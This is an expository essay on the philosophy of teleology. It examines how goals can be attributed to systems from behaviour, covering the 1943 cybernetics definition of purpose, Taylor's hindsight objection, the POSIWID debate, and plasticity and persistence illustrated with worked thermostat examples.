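# Having a Goal and Reaching It: Attributing Purposes to Systems from Observable Behaviour

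## The difference between having a goal and reaching it

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* ("end" or "goal"), is the study of goals, functions and purposes. Biologists, engineers and ordinary speakers use its vocabulary all the time. A falcon dives to catch a vole. A thermostat runs the boiler to keep a room at 20 degrees, and kidneys and muscles work to hold the water content of the blood near 90 per cent. Each description connects a behaviour with an outcome that may come later or, as often happens when a falcon dives, not at all.

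A *goal* is the outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed, whether or not that outcome occurs. *Fulfilment* is the occurrence of the outcome, and a system is *goal-directed* if it has a goal. Since the 1940s, philosophers, biologists and engineers have argued over what makes a system goal-directed, and whether an observer can establish this from its behaviour without assuming beliefs, desires or other hidden states.

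### Four combinations

Having a goal and reaching it can come apart in both directions, as a heat-seeking missile and a loose stone on a hillside illustrate.

| | The outcome occurs | The outcome does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **It was the system's goal** | The missile chases an aircraft and hits it | The missile veers after a decoy flare and the aircraft escapes |
| **It was not** | The stone falls and blocks a drain | The stone rolls past the drain and stops in the grass |

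We can find out whether an outcome occurred and still not know whether it was the system's goal. The philosopher Matthew Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), holds that a missile lured away by decoys still had the goal of destroying its target. That seems right, but it is hard to say why, since a stone lying in the grass doesn't destroy the target either. In a companion article, *The property of goal-directedness* (2024), Tugby asks what separates a system that has a goal and never reaches it from a system with no goal at all.

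The four boxes only make sense for a specified outcome. The stone did reach the grass and the missile did reach the flare, so whether either counts as reaching the outcome depends on which outcome is meant.

### Functions and good results

A goal differs from a *function*, which is what a part or a tool is for. The metal strip inside a thermostat has the function of gauging temperature, while the thermostat as a whole has the goal of holding the room at 20 degrees. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, illustrates the difference with a stag's antlers. It makes sense to ask what the antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are a structure and only behaviour, processes or whole organisms can have goals. Functions also differ from accidental benefits. Noses are useful for supporting glasses, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in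 Biology* (1996, revised 2026) treats this as a case of accidental utility that a theory of function ought to exclude.

When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two usually coincide. Saying that a bird's dance has the function of attracting mates is practically the same as saying that attracting mates is its goal. But the two can differ, as in an example Okasha discusses from the philosopher Larry Wright, who wrote in 1973 about freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. Wright took the goal of this movement to be a roughly constant level of light, which an experimenter can check with artificial lamps, and its function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong, since the benefit is more likely the avoidance of predators, but accepts that a behaviour's function can be something that merely accompanies its goal. In either case,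 an experimenter could use the lamps to identify the goal but not to find out which effect natural selection had favoured, which determines the function on the standard evolutionary theory.

On the theory Tugby defends, a part performs a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. Anyone who accepts this needs a way to find the system's goal that does not rely on knowing what the parts are for. Otherwise, the reasoning is circular.

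A goal is also different from a good result. If the blocked drain would otherwise have carried oil into a pond, the stone has protected the fish without having any goal. A system can also have a bad goal. Tugby repeats an example from 1950 of a weapon that turns out, against its designer's intention, to be organised so as to kill innocent people. Some philosophers still think that value belongs in the account. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* argues that attempts to define goal-directedness in purely descriptive terms fail because they leave value out. This is a thesis about what makes an outcome a goal, and it does not justify inferring a goal from every welcome outcome. Bedau is equally clear that an observer's interest does not make an outcome a goal. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal, and there are surely undiscovered organisms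 whose goals interest nobody.

### Why do without hidden states?

For human beings, we can tell the rows of the table apart by what the person intended. Someone who walks to the shop for milk and finds it shut still had the goal of buying milk, because she intended to buy it before she set out and the failed trip doesn't change that. Why not say the same about everything that has a goal?

One reason is that many candidates for goal-directedness have no intentions. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, whose arguments of the 1970s Okasha reviews, pointed to simple organisms, subsystems of organisms and inanimate machines. Nagel regarded a tadpole's development into a frog as a genuine goal-directed process, yet nothing in the tadpole's genetic material much resembles a desire to become a frog. Patrick Suppes, in a review of Nagel's *Teleology Revisited*, agreed that protozoa and plants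 are a problem for the account in terms of intentions. A defender of that account can reply that talk of goals in such cases is only an analogy with human wanting. Okasha thinks this reply may be defensible, even though the analogy is poor for a growing tadpole.

Another reason is that nobody can observe someone else's intentions. Nagel raised a similar objection to the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, guides it. Nagel argued that we cannot observe the program, yet we reliably judge which processes have goals, so the judgement must rest on something else. Okasha rightly finds this unconvincing, because how we can tell that something has a goal is a different question from what having a goal consists in. Doctors recognised many infections by their symptoms long before anyone could see a microbe, but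 the infections did not consist in the symptoms. So our inability to observe inner states is a reason to want a behavioural test, but it does not prove that there is nothing more to a goal than behaviour.

The remaining reason is that an intention is already a state directed at an outcome, so explaining a goal by an intention is, as Tugby puts it, explaining one teleological notion by another. This defeats the project of defining goals in wholly non-purposive terms, but it is no problem for someone who thinks that no such definition exists, a view Tugby is sympathetic to. Even that person might want a general account of goals, however. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett treats "goal" as a genus of which desire and intention are species, and considers the structure of the genus far more important than what distinguishes the species.

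### Two meanings of "internal"

Arguments about hidden states often confuse two different things inside a system. One is internal *mechanism*, such as the strip of two metals in an old thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes and works a switch. Anyone can see the strip by taking off the cover, and can describe it without mentioning minds. The other is a belief, a desire or an *internal representation*, meaning a state inside the system that stands for the goal. Opening the case may expose the physical part that does the representing, if there is one, but we still need an argument that it stands for anything.

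According to Okasha, Mayr counted the salmon's return to its native stream as goal-directed because a program guides it, but reserved "purposive" for behaviour in which the animal mentally represents the goal and acts in order to attain it. This distinction lets one talk about mechanisms without assuming minds. The boundary is open to dispute, since some philosophers claim that the position of a thermostat's dial literally represents the target temperature. If so, the dial would be both part of the mechanism and a representation of the goal.

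A stricter policy leaves out mechanism as well. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow adopted it in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a founding paper of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). They counted as behaviour any externally detectable change in an object relative to its surroundings, and they studied only how the object's output relates to its input. They contrasted this with the "functional" method, which investigates the object's inner organisation. The name is confusing, because the method is not specially concerned with function in the sense of what something, such as an antler, is for. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes the behavioural method as treating the inner workings as a black box. The method is attractive because it applies to systems as different inside as cats and torpedoes, which both chase things.

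A *behavioural criterion* is a test of whether a system has a goal. It uses only what the system does in observed or arranged circumstances, without either kind of inside information.

### Three strengths of "observable"

How much such a test can achieve depends on what we count as observable. The most limited evidence is a record of what the system actually did. For example, the track of a single missile might show only that it curved left and exploded near a flare. That track fits a missile directed at the aircraft but diverted by the flare, a missile directed at whatever is hottest, or a missile with a jammed fin that would have curved left even over an empty desert.

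Experiments provide more evidence. An engineer can launch similar missiles with the flares in different places, or with none, and see whether the path changes to match. If a jammed fin is causing the curve, the path will be the same every time. Tugby describes testing a hypothesis about a system's goal in this way, by putting the system in different situations and seeing whether its outward behaviour changes so as to reach the supposed goal. If it does, that is evidence for the hypothesis, and further tests can confirm it, even if the experimenter knows little about the machinery.

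But the missile that exploded cannot be flown again. We want to say that it would have hit the aircraft if the pilot had released no flares. This is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would happen if circumstances were different. Nagel himself sometimes spoke this way, remarking that if the blood had contained more or less water than it did, the kidneys, muscles or skin would have adjusted their activity. Trials with other missiles support the claim about the lost one, assuming it was like them. That assumption is fair for mass-produced missiles but much shakier for an animal doing something once in its life. So counterfactuals let us apply a criterion to a single failed attempt, where the record of behaviour is not enough, but they do so by going beyond anything an observer sees.

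### Must the future act on the present?

Much of the old suspicion of teleology has a different source, the worry that it requires backward causation. If the missile turned left in order to hit the aircraft, we seem to be explaining the turn by something that happens later, as if a future event could produce a present one. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) quotes Nagel on the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization", which Nagel considered a kind of superstition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces Mayr's list of what makes biologists uneasy about teleology, which includes backward causation alongside positing a special life-force, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attributing minds to things without them. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the idea of a cause later than its effect was the main reason teleology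 had been discredited, and regretted that scientists had discarded the notion of purpose along with it.

A goal can explain behaviour without a future event causing an earlier one, because the explanation holds even when the goal is never reached. Suppose the missile turns left and then loses the aircraft. No hit occurs, so a hit cannot have caused the turn. Yet "in order to hit the aircraft" explains this turn just as well as it explains the turn of a missile that succeeds. Two missiles might fly identical paths until one pilot releases the flares, and it would be bizarre to attribute the early part of one flight to a future collision and the early part of the other to something else. Tugby makes the basic point with a knife, which can have the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, in which case no later event exists to be the cause.

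Whatever makes the behaviour directed must therefore be in place by the time the behaviour happens. Opinions differ about what it is. Mayr pointed to the program, which exists before the process begins. Von Glasersfeld, writing about everyday searches for lost keys and telephone numbers, pointed to past experience. Tugby suggests that talk of functions is at least partly about capabilities a thing has now, whether or not it ever uses them. The hard question is which present or past facts make the behaviour directed at this outcome and not at another.

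### Four demands on a criterion

An adequate criterion for having a goal has to allow for failure. If a system counts as having a goal only when it reaches that goal, then the lost missile had no goal, and the upper right-hand box of the table is empty by definition.

It also has to exclude outcomes that merely happen. The stone in the drain is an easy case. The marble in the bowl is harder, because it rolls back to the bottom whichever way it is pushed up the side. Bedau observes that nature is full of systems that settle into an equilibrium like this, and quotes Nagel's admission that if they all counted as goal-directed, the concept would no longer differentiate anything. A faulty thermostat that steadily holds the room at 30 degrees would also acquire 30 degrees as its goal, and we could no longer call it faulty for missing 20. Some philosophers don't fully accept the demand to exclude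 such cases, and say that the marble is goal-directed to a very slight degree.

The criterion should also pick out one goal rather than many. Tugby mentions nights when a baby son cried and both parents slept through it. He could have been crying for milk, play or a cuddle. This problem, where several goals fit the same behaviour, is called *underdetermination*. It gets worse once we allow for failure, because the outcome that would have given the best clue is missing. If having a goal consists only in patterns of behaviour, there may be no fact about which goal the baby had, rather than a fact we don't know.

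Finally, a definition of a goal that does not presuppose goals cannot contain purposive words. The biologist E. S. Russell, whom Tugby quotes, found the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour in "the active persistence of directive activity towards its goal". This describes the behaviour well, but "directive" and "goal" are the words that need defining. The definition must also avoid "trying", "intending" and "in order to". Less obvious words such as "error" and "obstacle" need care too, since something can be an obstacle only to a system with a goal. Some of these words can be replaced with terms that do not presuppose goals. For example, Tugby defines a disturbance, using only causes and effects, as whatever would prevent a given outcome if the system made no compensating change.

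## Defining purpose by the end that behaviour reaches

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a definition of purpose that would apply to both cats and torpedoes. Wiener and Bigelow had been developing systems to aim anti-aircraft guns. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, the three realised that a machine could behave like a human gunner only if it was goal-directed. Most of the problems with their definition arise because it ties a goal to the final condition of a behaviour. If a purpose depends on where behaviour ends up, it is unclear how anything could fail to reach its goal.

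### Sorting behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as any externally detectable change. They admitted that this definition was too broad to be useful, so they narrowed it with four divisions. Each division after the first splits only the behaviour that has the property tested for in the previous one.

| Division | Question that decides it | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | A clock driven by its spring | A thrown stone |
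| Purposeful or purposeless | Can we interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | A target-seeking torpedo | A clock |
| With or without feedback | Do signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is under way? | An amoeba following a source | A snake striking at a frog |
| Predictive or not | Does the object respond to where its target is going to be? | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba |

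An active object can get its energy from elsewhere, as long as it stores that energy before using it. A wound clock is therefore active. A thrown stone is passive because the energy of its flight comes straight from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because it only directs energy that stays in the moving air. Only active behaviour can be purposeful in this scheme, so a vulture that glides down to a carcass would have no goal until it flapped its wings. It is hard to see why having a goal should depend on where the energy comes from. However, Rosenblueth and colleagues did not claim much for the order of their divisions. They said that each one arbitrarily picks out a feature they found interesting, and that many other classifications were possible.

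The last division has little to do with whether something has a goal, but it shows how much an observer can learn about a thing without looking inside it. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which the three called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because the scent gives it information about place but not time.

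### What "purposeful" means

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For a torpedo, this would mean being in the same place as the ship at the same time. The definition suits pursuit better than regulation, because a thermostat's target of 20 degrees is not a position relative to anything, and the thermostat has to keep regulating after the room reaches that temperature.

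Rosenblueth and colleagues anticipated the question of who may interpret behaviour as purposeful, and on what grounds, and answered it with an example. When we decide to drink from a glass, we select the purpose and the movements follow automatically, without our commanding particular muscles to contract in a particular order. They concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation. They suggested that physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the motor areas of the brain because stimulation sets off the movement without setting off a purpose.

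This is a strange defence for a behavioural definition because it relies on our awareness of our own voluntary acts, which nobody else can observe. It also does not help to justify attributing purposes to torpedoes. The three conceded that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept because they found it useful.

### Four machines

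They judged particular machines, partly to refute the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is not, since its makers designed it to be purposeless. A clock is not purposeful either, because although its designer had a purpose and it runs in an orderly way, there is no specific final condition towards which its movement "strives". People use guns for definite purposes, but they can also fire them at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to what a gun does. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful. Engineers had coined the word *servomechanism* for machines of this kind.

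Most people would agree with these verdicts, but the definition doesn't imply them. Someone could interpret a clock as directed to midnight. The paper rules this out with the word "strives", which implies purpose as much as the word being defined. It rules out the gun with the word "intrinsic", which does not appear in the definition.

Another of their examples makes the gun harder to exclude. As a case of purposeful behaviour without feedback, they mentioned a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object, although the machine is insensitive to light. Like that machine, a gun on a stand pointing at a lamp has been aimed by a person and cannot detect its target, so either both are purposeful or neither is.

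### Negative feedback

The most influential part of the paper is its account of feedback. In a flush toilet, for example, a rod connects a float on the water in the tank to a valve. When the water level falls, the float falls with it and opens the valve. As the tank refills, the float rises and shuts the valve. This is *negative feedback*, in which the difference between the present state and a target state controls behaviour that reduces the difference. In positive feedback the effect adds to its own cause, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds into a howl. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces the float mechanism back to a water clock that Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic, built in Alexandria in the third century BC.

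Rosenblueth and colleagues called purposeful behaviour "teleological" only when negative feedback controls it. This restriction made "teleological" much more precise than "purposeful". It also identified a present cause for the behaviour, such as the difference between the current water level and the mark on the tank.

They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which does not fit well with their own class of purposeful behaviour without it. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog so fast that signals from its eyes probably could not reach its muscles in time to correct the movement. They seem to have meant that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some point, so it has to see the frog before it strikes, even if nothing it sees during the strike changes the movement.

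The idea was older than the vocabulary. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry described the same kind of process in 1917, under the name "compensatory adjustment". Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, wrote it as an equation, which in slightly simplified symbols is

O + E − R = O

where O is the normal state of the system, E is the change that the environment makes to it and R is the system's response. If an open window would warm a house by three degrees on a hot day, the cooling has to take three degrees away. Perry's mechanical examples were the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine. He excluded the candle flame, which bends in a gust of wind and then recovers its shape. The flame does nothing to counteract the wind, and simply burns as before once the wind has dropped.

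Perry was more careful with the word "purpose" than the cyberneticians were. He thought applying it to a thermostat would not be nonsense, but he preferred to reserve it for adjustments that can themselves be modified. A thermostat follows a fixed rule. It switches on because the room is cold, and Perry saw no sense in adding that it also does so because of the result this will have.

### The patient who spills the water

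The 1943 paper gives its own example of failing to reach a goal. A patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, shows no obvious disturbance at rest. When someone asks him to pick up a glass of water and drink from it, his hand swings more and more widely the closer the glass gets to his lips, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared him with a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots. Each overshoot produces a stronger signal to turn back, so the machine overshoots by more the next time and eventually misses the light altogether. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback of this kind.

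The final condition in their definition must be one that the behaviour need not reach. Otherwise the patient's goal was to spill the water, yet they said that his purpose was not fulfilled. Only the word "directed" can then connect the behaviour to its goal. Read this way, the definition allows for the patient's failure but gives an observer no way of establishing what he was failing to do. We know that he meant to drink because someone asked him to and he went along with it.

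Negative feedback does better, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose the hand is off its proper path, and at each step the nervous system moves it back by *k* times its distance from the path. The new error is then (1 − *k*) times the old one. If *k* is 0.5, an error of 8 centimetres shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If *k* is 2.5, an error of 8 becomes −12, then 18, then −27, where the minus sign means that the hand is on the other side. The two cases have the same target and the same form of rule, and differ only in the strength of the correction. Someone who knew that the hand followed a rule of this form could calculate the target from three successive positions, even in the second case, where the hand never settles there.

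But the observer has to know that, because the measurements alone would also fit a hand that something was pushing off its path with growing force. The paper explains the spill by saying that badly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation, and this raises another problem. If having a goal required feedback that was negative at the time, the patient would lose his goal just as the shaking got out of control. It seems better to say that he has a system for correcting errors and that it is working badly. This is a claim about how he is built, or about what he would do under easier conditions, and neither is part of the record of what his hand did.

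### The hindsight objection

The words "final condition" and "may be interpreted" together expose the definition to an objection. It goes like this:

1. Every process ends in some state, or is in some state when the observer stops watching.
2. In that state, the object stands in some relation of time or space to something else.
3. A behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a final condition of this kind.
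4. Nothing limits which interpretations we may make.
5. So we may interpret any process as directed to wherever it ended, and calling that its "purpose" adds nothing to the record of what happened.

A clock is a better illustration than a stone rolling downhill, which could be excluded as passive before the question of purpose arose. In *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article about the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", Rózsahegyi considers a wall clock that stops at 11. The clock runs on its own stored energy and ends with its hands in a definite position. Rózsahegyi says 11 o'clock was obviously not its goal, because the position in which the hands stopped is irrelevant to understanding how the clock behaved before. That is surely right, but the 1943 definition does not require the final state to help us understand earlier behaviour.

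In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition. He observed that the paper proposing it used the word "correlation" only once, without defining it. He took the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, which is why the second premise is so easy to satisfy. He also noted that, on the paper's definition of behaviour, a static object "behaves" if the things around it are moving.

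Taylor also mentioned a stricter sense of "correlation", a constant relation between kinds of things, but thought it would not alter their argument. It would help a little, because nobody can establish a constant relation from a single stopped clock. But a clock that always runs down eight days after winding would still meet the stricter standard, even though running down is no more its goal than stopping at 11.

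Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. We might say that a torpedo's goal was the ship, rather than the seabed where the wreckage came to rest, only because we know what navies want from torpedoes. In a rejoinder later in the exchange, he credited the psychologist C. A. Mace with a cogent argument, published in 1935, that one can plausibly select any actual result of an apparently teleological process as its end. Taylor made an exception for one's own purposes, since a person doesn't have to watch what she does to find out what she is after. He accordingly used beliefs and desires in his own account of purpose.

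If the objection succeeds, the definition is empty and also makes it impossible for a system to fail to reach its goal. Wherever a missile ends up, the definition would count that place as its goal.

Perry had identified the missing condition more than thirty years earlier. Something happens for the sake of a result only if its having that result and not another helps explain why it happens. A body that slows down, for example, finally comes to rest. We notice rest because it differs in kind from motion, but it plays no special part in determining what the body does. The body no more slows down for the sake of stopping than for the sake of any low speed it passes through on the way. If a striking final state were enough, Perry pointed out, we could call the dissipation of all useful energy the purpose of the cosmos. Perry's condition excludes the clock that stops at 11, but an observer still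 needs a way to tell when something meets it.

### The reply of 1950

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, argued that a claim about a system's goal is a hypothesis. It predicts what the system will do in changed circumstances, and observation can refute it. They also held that purposefulness comes in degrees, and that the aims of a machine's designer are irrelevant to whether the machine has a purpose.

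They asked their readers to consider a car that is following a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what important difference it makes to our analysis whether the driver is a human being or a set of suitable sensors and controls. The same example shows how testing answers the hindsight objection. Suppose the man jumps aside, the car ends up in a hedge, and someone then names the hedge as the goal. If that is right, the car should also head for the hedge when the man runs the other way. If it turns and follows him instead, the hypothesis is false. The only way to save it is to say that the goal is wherever the car ends up, which doesn't predict where the car will go.

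So the fourth premise is false once we require interpretations to pass tests. The objection seemed powerful because "the end it reached" can mean either a particular place, such as the hedge, or whatever place the car reaches. The first meaning makes the claim testable and usually wrong, while the second makes it impossible to refute but uninformative.

Tests also better support the 1943 paper's verdicts. A clock restarted with slightly less tension in its spring will stop at a different hour, so 11 was not its goal. If the target moves after someone has aimed the gun, the gun keeps pointing where it was, whereas the torpedo turns when the ship moves. The snake's response depends on timing. If the frog moves before the strike, the snake strikes in a different direction, but if the frog moves during the strike, the snake misses. The snake differs from the gun even though neither can correct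 its aim after the movement has started. The machine that is blind to light behaves like the gun, and the 1943 paper should not have called it purposeful. A gun together with a marksman is a different system, which behaves more like the snake.

In defending the original definition, the reply implicitly replaces it. Whether the car has the goal of hitting the man now depends on how its path would change if he moved, not on where it finishes. A car that never hits anyone can pass this test, so a system can again have a goal and fail to reach it.

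Taylor accepted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties, but said that fundamental questions remained. At least one of his worries survives, because a test that eliminates the hedge cannot eliminate every rival at once. Rosenblueth and Wiener said that the goal of a torpedo that homes in on sound is the source of the sound. As long as ships are the only noisy things in the water, "the source of the sound" and "the ship" predict the same course. An engineer could separate them by towing a loudspeaker through the water, but she has to think of the alternative first. If the torpedo does go for the loudspeaker, the navy will say that it was deceived, while on Rosenblueth and Wiener's account it has reached its goal.

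Their example also shows that they were using "goal" in two ways. The philosopher Israel Scheffler, whose criticism Rózsahegyi reports, pointed out that a final condition lies in the future and cannot send signals, so whatever guides the torpedo must be an object that already exists, such as the ship. Scheffler concluded that the goal, on this theory, had to be the object. But Rosenblueth and Wiener also said that a light-sensitive machine may have the goal of seeking light or of avoiding it. Two such machines can take their signals from the same lamp and do opposite things, so Rózsahegyi infers that the goal has to be a relation between the machine and the lamp. This answer is better, and it fits the original talk of a final condition, provided we stop saying that the signals come "from the goal" and say instead that they come from the lamp, while the goal is to be near it or far from it.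 A pursuit in which no such object exists raises a separate difficulty.

The test may also count too many systems as having goals. Like the marble in the bowl, a pendulum always settles at its lowest point, so the hypothesis that this is its goal will survive repeated trials. Rosenblueth and Wiener could answer that the pendulum has a very low degree of purpose. That is reasonable, but we would then need to know what the degrees measure.

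### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Taylor faulted theories that let any result count as a purpose, but Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, came close to making that idea a principle. From 1979 he used the phrase "the purpose of a system is what it does", which admirers shorten to POSIWID. In *What is cybernetics?*, an address at the University of Valladolid, Beer (2002) called it a basic dictum that "stands for bald fact". He considered it a better starting point than the good intentions people usually attribute to a system. Quality Digest quotes his view that a good observer will impute a system's purpose "from its actions and thus from the resultant state".

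The "thus" is the questionable step. The resultant state is only where the system ended up, but its actions include what it does when something gets in its way, and these can reveal a goal it never reaches.

Beer's slogan is useful advice to managers. Executives can defend a failing arrangement for years by repeating what it is supposed to do, and the slogan directs them to look at what it does. It is a much stronger claim when taken as an account of what purposes are. Anil Dash's *Systems* (2024), a popular statement of the idea, says that "the machine is never broken" and that it is useful to start by assuming that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce. This may be a helpful starting assumption, but taken literally it implies that a thermostat stuck at 30 degrees is not broken.

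In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan by listing its absurd consequences. It would imply that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, that the purpose of the Ukrainian army is to be stuck in a stalemate and that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide. He added that nobody quotes the slogan when it is obviously true. *The Purpose of the System Is What it Does* (2025), a reaction on another blog, repeats his example that nobody uses it to prove that airlines exist to transport people, but people do use it to prove that the police exist to tolerate crime.

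Many readers objected, and Alexander (2025) answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. Some defended a weaker principle, that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. Alexander replied with the example of Iran's intelligence service, which has consistently failed to stop Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme. If we suppose that its purpose is to stop the infiltration, we can predict that it will question security staff and intercept Israeli messages, which we would otherwise have no more reason to expect than any other activity.

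He made the same argument about the hospital. Suppose its cure rate is about to rise from 66 per cent to 70, and someone proposes keeping it at 66 by getting one of the doctors to start drinking again. If the hospital's purpose were to cure exactly 66 per cent of patients, the managers should welcome the proposal. They would instead fire whoever made it, and they would probably adopt a cheap and easy policy that cured more people.

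Rosenblueth and Wiener gave essentially this reply to Taylor. A goal hypothesis is justified if it predicts what a system will do when circumstances change, and "66 per cent" fits the hospital's record perfectly but gives the wrong predictions. Alexander has a strong case against anyone who takes the slogan literally.

The best reply came from the commenter Aashish Reddy. In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes…*, he agrees that the slogan fails where the task is simply hard, as for cancer hospitals and armies facing a powerful enemy. He defends it where the bad results come from how an institution rewards and punishes its people. If a civil service talks about rapid change but rewards caution and slowness, he thinks it is reasonable to infer its purpose from its results. An army that could easily become more effective but doesn't might really exist to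 give status to an elite.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Alexander treats "purpose" and "goal" as synonyms. Reddy reserves goals for individuals with mental states and says that a system's purpose is what it is *for*, meaning the role it plays among other systems. That is closer to a function than to a goal, as in his example of a bird's wings, whose purpose is to enable flight. But he also says we know a thermostat's purpose because its mechanism responds to departures from a set temperature, which is a fact about what it would do if the room got colder. His distinction between hard tasks and bad incentives also depends on what would happen if the institution had a different structure. So even as Reddy uses it, the slogan works only if "what it does" includes what the system would do under other conditions.

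Another commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed a test that makes this explicit, drawn from the Catholic doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended results from merely foreseen ones. The test is whether the system would happily switch if it could keep the good result and lose the bad one. A bus company that could run its buses just as well without emissions presumably would, so the emissions are a side effect. Alexander found the test interesting but worried about a charity that pays its chief executive a high salary. The board, the staff and the donors would accept a way to help the poor just as much without paying him anything, but the chief executive would refuse it. If the charity's behaviour is a compromise between them, it is not clear whose answer counts as the charity's.

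## Reaching one outcome by many routes: plasticity and persistence

A car that turns whenever the man it is chasing turns can reach him by many routes. In the 1940s and 1950s, several biologists and philosophers based a criterion for having a goal on this feature. Russell (1945), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, saw directedness in every kind of organic activity, from development and physiology to behaviour. He described such activity as continuing until it reaches its goal and switching to other means when one fails.

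Later writers separated two features in this description. *Plasticity* is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. *Persistence* is compensating for disturbances on the way to that outcome. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) illustrates both with a homing torpedo. The torpedo is plastic because it finds its way to the ship whether it starts from the south or the west, and persistent because, if the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship once they have gone.

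In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj (2023) defines a system's goal as an outcome that the system has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach. His example is a rat in a maze with food at the centre. The rat gets to the food from any entrance, so its behaviour is plastic. If we block a passage, it finds another, and if we put a hurdle in its way, it climbs over, so its behaviour is also persistent. A rat that found the food from one entrance, but scratched its ear if it started anywhere else, would not have the food as its goal.

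Some behaviour that looks organised lacks persistence. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports Nagel's example of the knee-jerk reflex. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, but if someone holds the leg down, the body does not find another way to raise the foot. Nagel used the reflex as a counterexample to Mayr, because a program controls it but it has no goal.

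An observer can also miss plasticity by recording too little. A Skinner box, a cage in which an animal presses a lever, counts the presses automatically. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, this equipment led experimenters to ignore how the animal got to the lever and which paw it used. The count would be the same whether the animal had one fixed movement or could press the lever in twenty ways.

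### Two heated rooms

Suppose a room loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. In one version, a thermostat set to 20 °C drives a heater with a maximum output of 2 kilowatts. In the other, the heater always gives out 1 kilowatt. A room's temperature stops changing when the heat coming in equals the heat going out, so

T = w + 10h

where T is the temperature at which the room settles, w is the temperature outside and h is the heater's output in kilowatts.

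| Outside | Output with thermostat | Room with thermostat | Room with fixed heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 2 kW | 10 °C | 0 °C |
| 0 °C | 2 kW | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| 5 °C | 1.5 kW | 20 °C | 15 °C |
| 10 °C | 1 kW | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| 20 °C | 0 kW | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| 25 °C | 0 kW | 25 °C | 35 °C |

The thermostat holds the room at 20 °C for any outside temperature from 0 to 20 °C. In colder weather, the heater runs at full power and the room settles 20 degrees above the outside temperature. In hotter weather, the heater is off and nothing cools the room. The fixed heater keeps the room at 20 °C only when it is exactly 10 °C outside.

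Whether the room with the fixed heater is also plastic depends on what we vary. If the outside stays at 10 °C and this room starts at 25 °C, it loses 1.5 kilowatts and gains 1, so it cools. If it starts at 15 °C, it loses only 0.5 kilowatts, so it warms. It reaches 20 °C from both sides, and if someone lets in cold air and then shuts the door, it gets back to 20 °C. If reaching the same temperature from different starting points and after brief disturbances were enough for having a goal, this room would also have the goal of being at 20 °C. The difference between the rooms shows up only when the outside temperature changes.

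### Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite allowed for this kind of change in his account of plasticity. A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to an outcome if it would lead to that outcome in more than one set of conditions. As Tugby notes, Braithwaite meant to include different environments, not only different positions within one environment. If we vary only the outside temperature, the system with the thermostat reaches 20 °C whenever it is between 0 and 20 °C outside, while the one with the fixed heater reaches it at only one outside temperature.

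The size of this set alone is too lenient a test. A deep cave might stay at 12 °C in all weathers because the weather doesn't reach it, not because the cave does anything to keep its temperature steady.

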